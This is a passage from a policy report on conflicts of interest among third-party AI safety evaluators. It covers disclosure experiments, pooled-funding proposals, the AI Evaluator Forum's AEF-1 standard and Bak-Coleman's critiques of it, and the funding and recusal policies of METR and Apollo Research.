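| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict gave figures about $3 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict went about $7 above. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also give advisers what the researchers call moral licence, because misleading someone feels fairer after a warning.

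Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by less than $2.50, which was too little to offset the rise and could be due to chance. Estimators' errors grew significantly, and the fall in their earnings was close to the usual threshold for significance.

The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to undervalue the coins. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved a guess closer to the true value, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. This is why the average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right even though individual guesses were worse. Disclosure still increased the errors after the researchers corrected for the undervaluation. The groups were also small for an experiment with so much influence on policy debates,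 with fewer than 30 advisers and fewer than 30 estimators in each.

Cain also describes a follow-up with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had much better information this time and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and advisers who disclosed the conflict suggested about $255,000. Disclosure again led advisers to exaggerate more, this time in a more realistic task. But it also had a benefit, because estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate.

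Clearer disclosure wording may not help readers much. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high (or too low). Others read a vague warning or were told that the number was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. But with about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and warning, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

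### When disclosure helps

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews later experiments on disclosure, which have produced conflicting results. Some suggest that disclosure does less harm when there are feedback, sanctions and professional norms, which the coin-jar experiment mostly lacked. Cain and Banker doubt that the positive results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is reasonable, since conflicts of interest often bias people who believe they are being honest.

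The evidence on reputation is also mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion does not transfer well to AI, because readers of an evaluation do not usually choose the evaluator. Evaluators therefore compete to please developers, and that kind of competition encouraged rating shopping before 2008.

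Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly alongside unbiased advice. This remedy is probably the most useful finding for AI. If Larkfield, the invented host from earlier, disclosed its free computing credits, readers could judge its report better by comparing it with a report on the same model from an evaluator without such ties.

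These experiments also tested disclosure only to people who had to use the advice. A manager who learns that a tester owns shares in a developer can take the tester off the project instead of guessing the size of the bias. The case for internal disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for relying on a paragraph at the end of a report. Public disclosure is still useful because journalists and rival evaluators can use it to decide which results to check. But Cain argues that people sometimes go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule. If a rule covered only payments, for example, an AI evaluator could avoid it by taking free model access instead of cash.

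Experiments on students with coin jars are limited evidence about how professional AI evaluators behave. Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how conflicts of interest, cognitive biases and working conditions affect AI evaluators' judgment. In a simple study, researchers could give several teams the same test logs, tell them different things about who is paying, and compare how they describe the danger.

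### Proposals for pooled funding

The most detailed voluntary scheme is the AI Assessment Fund, which Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 percent. At that rate, a company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. Philanthropists could also contribute. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different developer after a set period.

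An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set entry requirements for assessors, such as a record of red teaming and good internal security, and approve a list of evaluation methods. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

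The weak point is that developers would join voluntarily. One that disliked its assessments could stop paying, and it is unclear what sanction would matter to a company willing to leave. The mandatory fees that Kalkar and colleagues propose would avoid this problem but require legislation.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants governments as well as companies to contribute to a pool of money for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that she fears a repeat of what happened with bond ratings, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of a pool. Public money would make the fund less vulnerable to a developer withdrawing, but it would also give governments some influence over evaluators, which could matter when a government wants to use the model being tested.

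Anthropic's support has not yet changed how it pays evaluators. In September 2026 it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly because it is urgent, but believes that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The reported statement gives no date for the change. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. A fund built on their 0.05 percent could pay for only a small part of the evaluations inside companies if those evaluations cost this much.

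A government could also pay for everything itself instead of pooling. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes this for classified tests of models' cyberattack skills. The Defense Department would assign each test to a federally funded research centre, a type of nonprofit that works mainly for the government and may take little outside work. The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. Developers would have no financial hold over these centres, but the centres would depend on their sponsoring department. Their reports would be classified, so outsiders could not check them for bias towards the department.

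### Who would assign the evaluators

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would leave most of the problem in place if developers kept choosing them, because evaluators would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, which experts have called a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

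The fund's administrator should therefore make the assignments, but this gives the administrator a lot of power over evaluators, who would depend on the fund for work as they now depend on developers. If developers could replace the administrator or cut their contributions to the fund at will, they would collectively regain their influence. They all have an interest in cheap, quick evaluations, even if they might welcome a harsh report on a rival. A formula for contributions, multi-year commitments and a board that developers do not control would help limit their influence.

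Assigning evaluators at random would also limit the administrator's discretion. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers randomly assigned plants to audit firms in proportion to each firm's capacity. An AI fund could do the same among evaluators qualified for a particular kind of test, after excluding any that have a conflict of interest with the developer being tested. In a field such as biological weapons, there may be only two or three qualified teams, so developers could often guess which one would be assigned. They still could not choose the most lenient team, and the fund could pay another team to repeat some of the tests.

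### Whether pooling ends access dependence

Pooled funding alone would not stop evaluators from depending on AI companies for access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, but it still needs them to give it access.

Access can also work as a reward. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026 under terms that required Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. There may be good security reasons to start with limited access, but the evaluator then stands to gain if the first review goes smoothly, whoever pays for it.

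A fund could reduce the problem by making access a condition of membership. Developers would agree in advance to admit whichever evaluator the fund assigned, on standard terms covering test length, model versions and the right to publish. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer could not obtain a pass by withholding information. Both measures would work better if backed by law, because a voluntary member could still leave the fund.

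Gujarat had such a law. The regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. In the previous year it had disconnected about a tenth of the plants in the study at least once, for various violations. Even so, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in each year of the experiment. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others chose to risk the penalty. The new payment rules did not significantly change how many plants took part.

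## AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 is a standard that AI evaluators wrote for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025, under the title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It sets conditions an evaluation should meet to count as independent and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete.

Which evaluators count as independent has mattered more since September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators have no uniform rules for handling conflicts of interest with these companies. AEF-1 is probably the closest thing they have to a shared set of rules.

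### The Forum and its members

Transluce's *Governance* describes the Forum as a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce, itself a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organisations. They include METR, the standards group Guidelight and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

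Some of these members get much of their money from people with a stake in AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and no developer paid Transluce directly. If the Anthropic employees counted as a single client, their share would be more than twice the 15 percent threshold in the accountants' ethics code. That comparison overstates the pressure if there are many donors, since none of them could withdraw the whole sum. But the donors may well have a common interest in the value of Anthropic's shares.

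METR relies on donations too, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies have given it free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. METR uses the tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

Bak-Coleman, a social scientist, has mapped the links between AI companies, donors and the Forum's members. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran an AI programme at a philanthropic organisation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the map is incomplete and that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, do not fit the pattern.

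The Forum has its own conflict of interest, because the people who wrote AEF-1 work for organisations that have to follow it. Kalkar and colleagues list Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and the Forum's chair, as its first author. Other authors include Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also mentions its staff's contribution. A strict rule about past employers would restrict the authors' colleagues, and a strict rule about donors would threaten their budgets. Strict rules about how developers treat evaluators would make the authors' work easier without burdening them. The standard is largely tougher on developers than on evaluators, as one would expect from these incentives.

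This does not show bad faith. Evaluators know better than anyone how a developer can interfere with a test, and no regulator was writing rules for them. The Forum's conflict is also milder than if it licensed evaluators, which is the case Kalkar and colleagues worry about. It would become more serious if a government or a large customer began treating compliance with AEF-1 as proof that an evaluator is independent.

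### What AEF-1 forbids and what it makes public

Much of the standard concerns working conditions. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluators need to be able to send the model open-ended queries and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. These conditions apply to each evaluation separately, so an organisation can meet AEF-1 in one report and fall short in the next.

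The standard's second section contains its independence clauses, several of which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, normally the developer, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and lists particular ties.

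| Situation | Section | What AEF-1 requires |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed developer controls the evaluator | 2.2 | Not allowed |
| A competitor of the developer owns equity in the evaluator | 2.4(3) | Disclosure |
| Someone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | 2.4(5) | Disclosure |
| Any other potential conflict relevant to the evaluation | 2.4, general clause | Disclosure |

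Only the first row is a ban, and it is narrow because a developer can strongly influence an evaluator without controlling it. Larkfield, the invented host from earlier, took free computing credits from the developer Corvane, advised it on safeguards and employed a researcher who owned Corvane's shares. None of these ties gives Corvane control of Larkfield in the ordinary sense of the word. Larkfield could therefore keep all three and satisfy these clauses by disclosing them, unless the policy it had to write under section 2.3 was stricter.

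Section 2.3 leaves a lot for the evaluator to decide, and Transluce's policy, which cites that section, is an example of what an evaluator can add. Transluce takes no funding that would give a funder editorial control over its work. It may accept payment for an evaluation, but it must then disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too. It had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. The Forum's clearest statement on payment that depends on the findings is its open letter of September 2026, which opposes any such reward for embedded evaluators.

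Editorial control has been harder to secure in practice. In spring 2026, a few months after AEF-1 appeared, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. A general veto is hard to reconcile with AEF-1's condition that evaluators control how they present their results.

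Anthropic let the critical review appear without redactions, which is some evidence that it did not intend to use the veto to suppress criticism. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if nothing came out. But METR wrote the review knowing that Anthropic could block it. METR described the process as a pilot and wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

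### Compliance and adoption

Evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist themselves and can publish it with their results. Readers can check whether the evaluator answered the questions and published a conflict policy, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the evaluator follows the policy or whether a "no" on the checklist is true.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, says a professional association for AI assurance providers should have, among other things, published membership criteria, active vetting of applicants, a complaints process with a route for whistleblowers, investigations, and the power to remove a member from the register. AEF-1 is a standard and a checklist, so it cannot provide these functions. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), partly acknowledges this by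 calling for conditions like AEF-1's to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

The letter gives three examples of early adoption. Transluce used the standard for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and SecureBio refers to it in its principles for AI work. Staff from all three organisations helped write AEF-1, so their adoption shows that evaluators can use the standard in real projects but is little evidence of whether other evaluators find it reasonable. Adoption by a developer would be more significant, because developers control the access and publication terms that much of the standard covers.

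### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

After Bak-Coleman's first post, on November 28, 2026, people involved in the Forum's work pointed him to AEF-1 as their independence guidelines. He critiqued it in a second post on December 3. He notes that AEF-1 has about 19 pages and 39 references, nearly all of them about AI and about a third of them to the authors' own work. In his view, the authors ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest and so left gaps that other fields closed long ago.

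Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented evaluator who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. The same investor who backed the company funds the new organisation through a charity. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there with a much higher salary and new equity. He also worries that a harsh report would mean no further invitations, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman points out that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

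That is true of the checklist's specific questions, but the general clause in section 2.4 covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. An evaluator whose sister runs the assessed company and has just offered him a job plainly has such a conflict, and he would violate AEF-1 by not disclosing it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much a general clause can achieve.

The general clause probably cannot do much alone, because the evaluator decides what counts as relevant. A specific question leaves less room for that judgment. Someone who leaves a tie out of a general disclosure can say that it did not seem important, but a false "no" to a specific question is a statement that others can disprove. Each of Bak-Coleman's objections therefore has some force even where the general clause applies, although some are much stronger than others.

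AEF-1's checklist question on employment is whether anyone on the evaluation staff does "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". This covers only current work, so someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has an offer to start next month can answer "no". Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats an interest as relevant if it existed within the 48 months before submission.

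He gives examples from Forum members. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI, which lists them as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. The researcher later co-authored the Transluce mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so the earlier work would fall well within a 48-month period. The threat here may be self-review as much as loyalty or money, depending on how much of that work the new evaluation covered. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

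In another case, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and METR's checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organisations. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own published disclosures for the job talks, so disclosure beyond the checklist question worked here, but the omission of the OpenAI job suggests that evaluators cannot count on such disclosure.

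This is the strongest criticism and the easiest to address. A look-back period for disclosure, unlike a cooling-off period, would not exclude anyone from the work. The Forum could add one question about work for a developer in the past few years and another about job offers or negotiations.

Section 2.2 bars control by the company under assessment but does not mention its rivals. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching the clause. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that section 2.4(3) would at least require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity. His real example is Goodfire, an AI company in which Anthropic invested in 2025 and which became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. He notes that nothing public indicates whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

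The wording supports him on control. An evaluator owned by a rival could gain from exaggerating a model's dangers, and would learn about the developer's unreleased products. It seems odd to forbid one kind of control and only require disclosure of the other. A competitor could also control an evaluator without equity, through a large grant or contract, which would fall under the general clause. The Forum's open letter is already stricter than its standard on this point, because it says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators. Moving that sentence into section 2.2 would close most of the gap. Minority investments would still be allowed, and disclosure is probably the right remedy for small ones.

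**Relatives and colleagues.** Bak-Coleman contrasts direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant with the interests of other relatives, friends and colleagues. In his invented case, a specific question about shares would miss the sister. US audit rules draw a similar line for shareholdings but cover more relatives for jobs. An audit firm loses its independence if a parent, sibling or adult child of someone on the audit has a role in the client's accounting or financial reporting. AEF-1 could likewise ask whether a close relative holds a senior or safety-related job at the developer.

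No checklist could cover every tie between friends and former colleagues in such a small field. One METR board member used to be METR's chief operating officer and was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and ties like this must be common. They matter most when one evaluator checks another's work, which several proposals for AI auditing rely on. A reviewer could reasonably state whether they have worked with the people under review, but requiring everyone to list their friends would produce long disclosures that few people would read.

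**Future access.** Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with access dependence, an evaluator's fear of not being invited back, and he is right that the standard does not remove it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reaches a similar view. It points out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access, and it also raises the questions of whether the evaluator can keep testing as new models come out and whether it can look for serious flaws without risking its access. An evaluation could meet every condition in AEF-1 while the evaluator avoided findings that might end the relationship.

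Disclosure is a weak remedy here because nearly every outside evaluator of unreleased models has the same conflict. Every report would say that the evaluator hopes to be invited back, and readers would learn nothing from it. It would be more useful to disclose how often the evaluator has worked with the developer, whether it has a contract for future access, and whether the developer cut its access after an earlier report. But evaluators cannot give themselves a right to return, so it is a little unfair to treat this as a drafting error.

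The last objection is that an evaluator can meet AEF-1 while its donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general clause might require disclosure if the evaluator knows about such a stake and considers it relevant, but the evaluator often won't know, particularly if the money comes through a charity.

Transluce's voluntary disclosure can leave out donors with a financial stake in AI companies. Its policy counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if the person worked for a developer when making the donation. Transluce's percentages would not include an outside investor, or a founder who left the year before and kept all their shares. The 38 percent figure is therefore a lower limit on the share of Transluce's income from people with a stake in AI companies, assuming the employees who donated still had one.

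It is less clear that such donors bias the results. Bak-Coleman gives no example of a donor changing a finding, and he objects to the structure itself. He compares it to oil companies' owners funding charities that in turn fund pollution monitors, and argues that the public would not trust the monitors whatever their motives. This argument is persuasive about appearances but weaker as a prediction about findings. Many people fund AI safety work because they think AI is dangerous, and they may prefer alarming reports to reassuring ones. That preference could partly offset any bias towards the companies, or a donor could favour one company and be hard on its rivals.

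*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* is less strict about philanthropy. It classes grants as resources the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period, and it treats credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. That seems right for a single project, but an evaluator that depends on grants for several years has to think about renewal, much as an auditor thinks about keeping a client.

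The greater danger may be that many evaluators share the same few donors, because readers would struggle to find a report from an evaluator without those ties for comparison. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so it could not reveal this pattern. The Forum could reveal it by publishing a joint register of its members' main donors and those donors' known holdings.

### What medicine does differently

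Bak-Coleman recommends medicine as a model because it has dealt with industry influence for much longer. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a conflict-of-interest policy about a page long and a standard disclosure form. Authors use the form to report all support for the work, however old, and other ties from the past 36 months. The form lists these ties by category, including grants, consulting fees, shares and unpaid leadership roles. Authors must report a consulting fee whether or not they consider it a conflict.

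Bak-Coleman describes a former OpenAI consultant who contributed to the Transluce report. A form like this would have required the consultant to disclose that work if it took place in the previous three years. The form is not better than AEF-1 in every respect. It has no separate category for job offers, so an author would have to report them under a catch-all question at the end. The US audit rule on job negotiations is a better model for handling these offers. The journal form also depends on honest answers, and it leaves readers to judge how far to discount a paper, which the disclosure experiments suggest they do badly.

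The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology require more than disclosure. They jointly write guidelines on treating heart disease, and a favourable recommendation can be worth a great deal to a manufacturer. Under their rules, a panel member's tie to a company is relevant even if the company only makes a product that "competes for use with a product addressed in the document". A member with such a tie may join the discussion, so the panel keeps their expertise, but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

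AI evaluators could adopt a version of this rule. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR rated each of the company's main claims, recording whether it agreed and whether the analysis had significant or critical flaws. In a review like this, someone with a tie to Anthropic or a competitor could explain the technical evidence to the team while others decided the ratings and the wording of the summary. This would suit small organisations that cannot do without an expert's knowledge.

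But the rule would protect an AI evaluation less well than a medical guideline. A guideline panel mostly judges published trials that all its members can read. In an AI evaluation, the people who run the tests produce the evidence, and a tester who stops trying too early has affected the result before anyone votes. A person with a conflict should therefore not take part in running the tests or in the final ratings. They could still comment on the test plan or answer questions about how a model works. Even then they might persuade the others, as one confident expert easily can in a team of four or five.

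### The Forum's side

The Forum can reasonably reply that AEF-1 is a first version and describes minimum conditions. It acknowledges in its letter that "far more work will be necessary" before embedded evaluation is effective. A short list of questions that evaluators answer may also do more good at this stage than a strict code that they ignore. The published checklists and disclosures also made much of Bak-Coleman's criticism possible.

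Section 2.3 is also meant to let evaluators go further in their own policies, and Transluce has done so. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a staff member also works for the developer, but Transluce would take that person off the evaluation, along with anyone who has a significant financial interest in the developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Transluce also discloses funding from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees, and as an organisation it holds no equity in any AI developer.

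Transluce's policy leaves some of the same gaps as AEF-1. It has no look-back period and does not mention job offers, so it covers past ties and job offers only if staff recognise them as potential conflicts and report them. Its minimum recusal rule applies to people who carry out an evaluation but not to those who oversee it, although overseers must report their conflicts and Transluce may choose to recuse them. The rule also covers only interests in the developer under assessment, so someone with a large holding in OpenAI could evaluate an Anthropic model without automatic recusal. A member of a heart-disease panel with that kind of tie to a competitor would lose their vote.

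## The policies of METR and Apollo Research

AEF-1 tells evaluators to write a conflict-of-interest policy but leaves most of its content to them. Two of the best-known evaluators disagree about whether a developer should pay for its own evaluation, the largest question such a policy has to settle. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations. Apollo Research asks the developers it evaluates to pay market price.

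### Apollo's case for charging developers

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out part of the organisation's internal policy. Apollo wants AI evaluation to follow the model of larger, established industries, so it generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work. It accepts that other mechanisms, possibly including pooled funding, could become promising once the field has matured.

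The Gujarat experiment partly supports this position, because underpaid auditors there probably skipped measurements. But the experiment also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, whereas Apollo's clients still choose Apollo, agree a price with it and decide whether to hire it again.

Apollo tries to limit the resulting conflict. It refuses contingent payment and any work that would misrepresent its research. Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer.

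The rule on grants and investments seems especially useful because, without it, a developer that could not reward a favourable report through the fee might make a donation a few months later. But it does not obviously cover gifts from a developer's employees or sales of other services. Apollo builds tools as well as doing research, and the published rules would not stop it from selling a developer a monitoring tool and later testing how well that developer monitors its models. The unpublished part of the policy may deal with this.

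The published rules also set no limit on the share of income that may come from one client. Even if the accountants' 15 percent threshold is too low for AI, Apollo could publish each client's share, though its norms do not commit it to doing so.

Every new project at Apollo starts at the highest level of confidentiality, and staff must make a case for lowering it. This is a sensible precaution for research that could help someone misuse a model, but it also means that outsiders may see too few of Apollo's findings to judge whether paying clients get gentler treatment.

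### METR's refusal of company money

METR's supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and several pooled philanthropic funds. METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The restriction on directed donations matters because wealthy people often give through charitable funds, which send the money on the donor's advice.

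In an earlier appeal for donations, METR was willing to take money from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed this willingness among its conflicting incentives. Under that rule, employees of a single developer could have supplied nearly half of METR's budget, and some of them might have built the model METR was testing. Transluce received 38 percent of its revenue from such employees. That share would have been within METR's old limit, but METR's current rule would forbid all of it.

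METR doesn't explain the change in its public account of its funding, but it can probably afford the rule more easily now. In late 2025, METR told potential donors that each of its three main research areas could use about $5 million in 2026. METR's *Updates* reports that by August 2026 the organisation had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator with less support might have to choose between gifts from developers' employees and fees from the developers.

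The new rule has the same gap as Transluce's disclosures, because it does not cover former employees or outside investors who own shares in AI companies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes an allegation about one such outside investor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2026, Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund foundations that support METR, which Protos did not verify. Moskovitz said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's list of supporters does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the two organisations in Bass's account, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their donors.

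Even if the allegation were true, the donation would not break METR's rule, because Moskovitz is not an employee of a frontier AI company. METR could deal with such cases by asking its largest donors whether they hold substantial stakes in AI companies and publishing the answers.

### Free tokens

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that companies provided compute credits even when its evaluations were still informal pilots.

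Tokens are income in kind, and METR does not state their value when it describes its funding. Suppose METR's cash income for one year were $71 million, although the commitments it has raised may cover a longer period. One developer's tokens would then have to be worth about $12.5 million to make up 15 percent of the combined total. METR could show whether it is near that level by publishing the tokens' list price.

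METR could also buy some of its tokens. It would still depend on developers for access, but much of its own research and engineering presumably runs on models that anyone can pay to use. If METR paid for those tokens itself, a developer could no longer punish it by raising its everyday costs.

Access also comes with limits on what METR's staff can say. According to guidance quoted in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff may make specific points about developers, such as that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no developer has a model close to some level of ability. This is reasonable because a denial from someone with inside access can reveal a secret. The drawback is that the people who know most about unreleased models have to be careful when they warn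 the public about them.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | Accepts none | Asks for fair market value |
| Other money from developers | Accepts none, but uses free tokens | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Not allowed for frontier companies | Not mentioned in the published rules |
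| Staff with a financial interest | Mitigation "where possible" | Recusal from that evaluation |
| Conflicts that remain | Disclosed in the assessment report | No published commitment |

METR has the stronger financial policy, but it depends on philanthropists willing to spend tens of millions of dollars, so few other evaluators could copy it. Apollo's funding model can grow with demand for evaluations, and this ability will matter more as laws begin to require them.

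### Government money

METR also receives public money. The UK's AI Security Institute funds METR and partners with it. The European AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, pays METR for technical assistance with its methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. METR describes this contract as a small part of its income but gives no figure for either source.

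These ties are probably less worrying than money from a developer, since neither body sells the models that METR tests. They also make METR less dependent on philanthropists who may own AI shares. But the AI Security Institute runs its own evaluations, and METR would be in an awkward position if asked to review them. The European contract creates a self-review threat, because METR would be poorly placed to judge any methods it had helped the AI Office choose. It could also gain an advantage over other evaluators if the office used similar criteria to score them.

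METR's unpaid advice to developers creates a larger self-review threat. METR prototyped the approach behind many companies' safety policies, in which a developer plans stronger safeguards for when its models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Published company policies*, METR offers to support developers exploring such policies, and its plans for 2026 included advising on them. It also reviews risk reports from at least one company that has adopted the approach. METR might find it harder than a newcomer would to conclude that the whole approach is failing. Banning the advice would waste scarce expertise, but METR could state in each review whether it had advised the company on the relevant policy.

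### Shares and relatives

METR's public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy says that METR will mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose any unmitigated ones in its assessment reports. The summary has no specific rule on shares, relatives or job talks and refers readers to a longer policy. The words "where possible" mean that METR could keep an expert with a serious conflict on an assessment as long as it disclosed the conflict in its report.

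Apollo's recusal rule is firmer, but it covers anyone "considered to have a financial interest" without defining that phrase. An evaluator's own shares clearly count, though it is less clear whether a spouse's shares or salary from the developer would.

Other small organisations have more precise rules. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, states in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) that a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. The reporter may write about its competitors if the article discloses the conflict. Staff may not own shares in individual companies that Transformer covers or in funds that focus on AI, but they may own broader index funds.

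An evaluator could adopt the rule on spouses almost unchanged. The ban on shares would be harder to adopt while staff cannot easily sell them, but it will become easier when developers list on the stock market, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026.

### The job talks

On November 5, 2026, METR published two documents about Anthropic. One reviewed the part of the company's August risk report that deals with AI systems automating research. The other assessed how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. The evaluator whose job talks with Anthropic were criticised by Bak-Coleman worked on the second document.

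METR disclosed the talks in the assessment, but Bak-Coleman mentions no other step. He does not make clear when the talks began, whether METR took the evaluator off any of the work, or whether a colleague checked what the evaluator had already done. Someone who entered talks in the last week, after finishing the analysis, would have had much less chance to affect the result than someone who spent two months interviewing possible future colleagues.

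The work involved close contact with Anthropic's staff. It ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's account at length and describes about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic employees also met the evaluators frequently, collected data for them and gave feedback.

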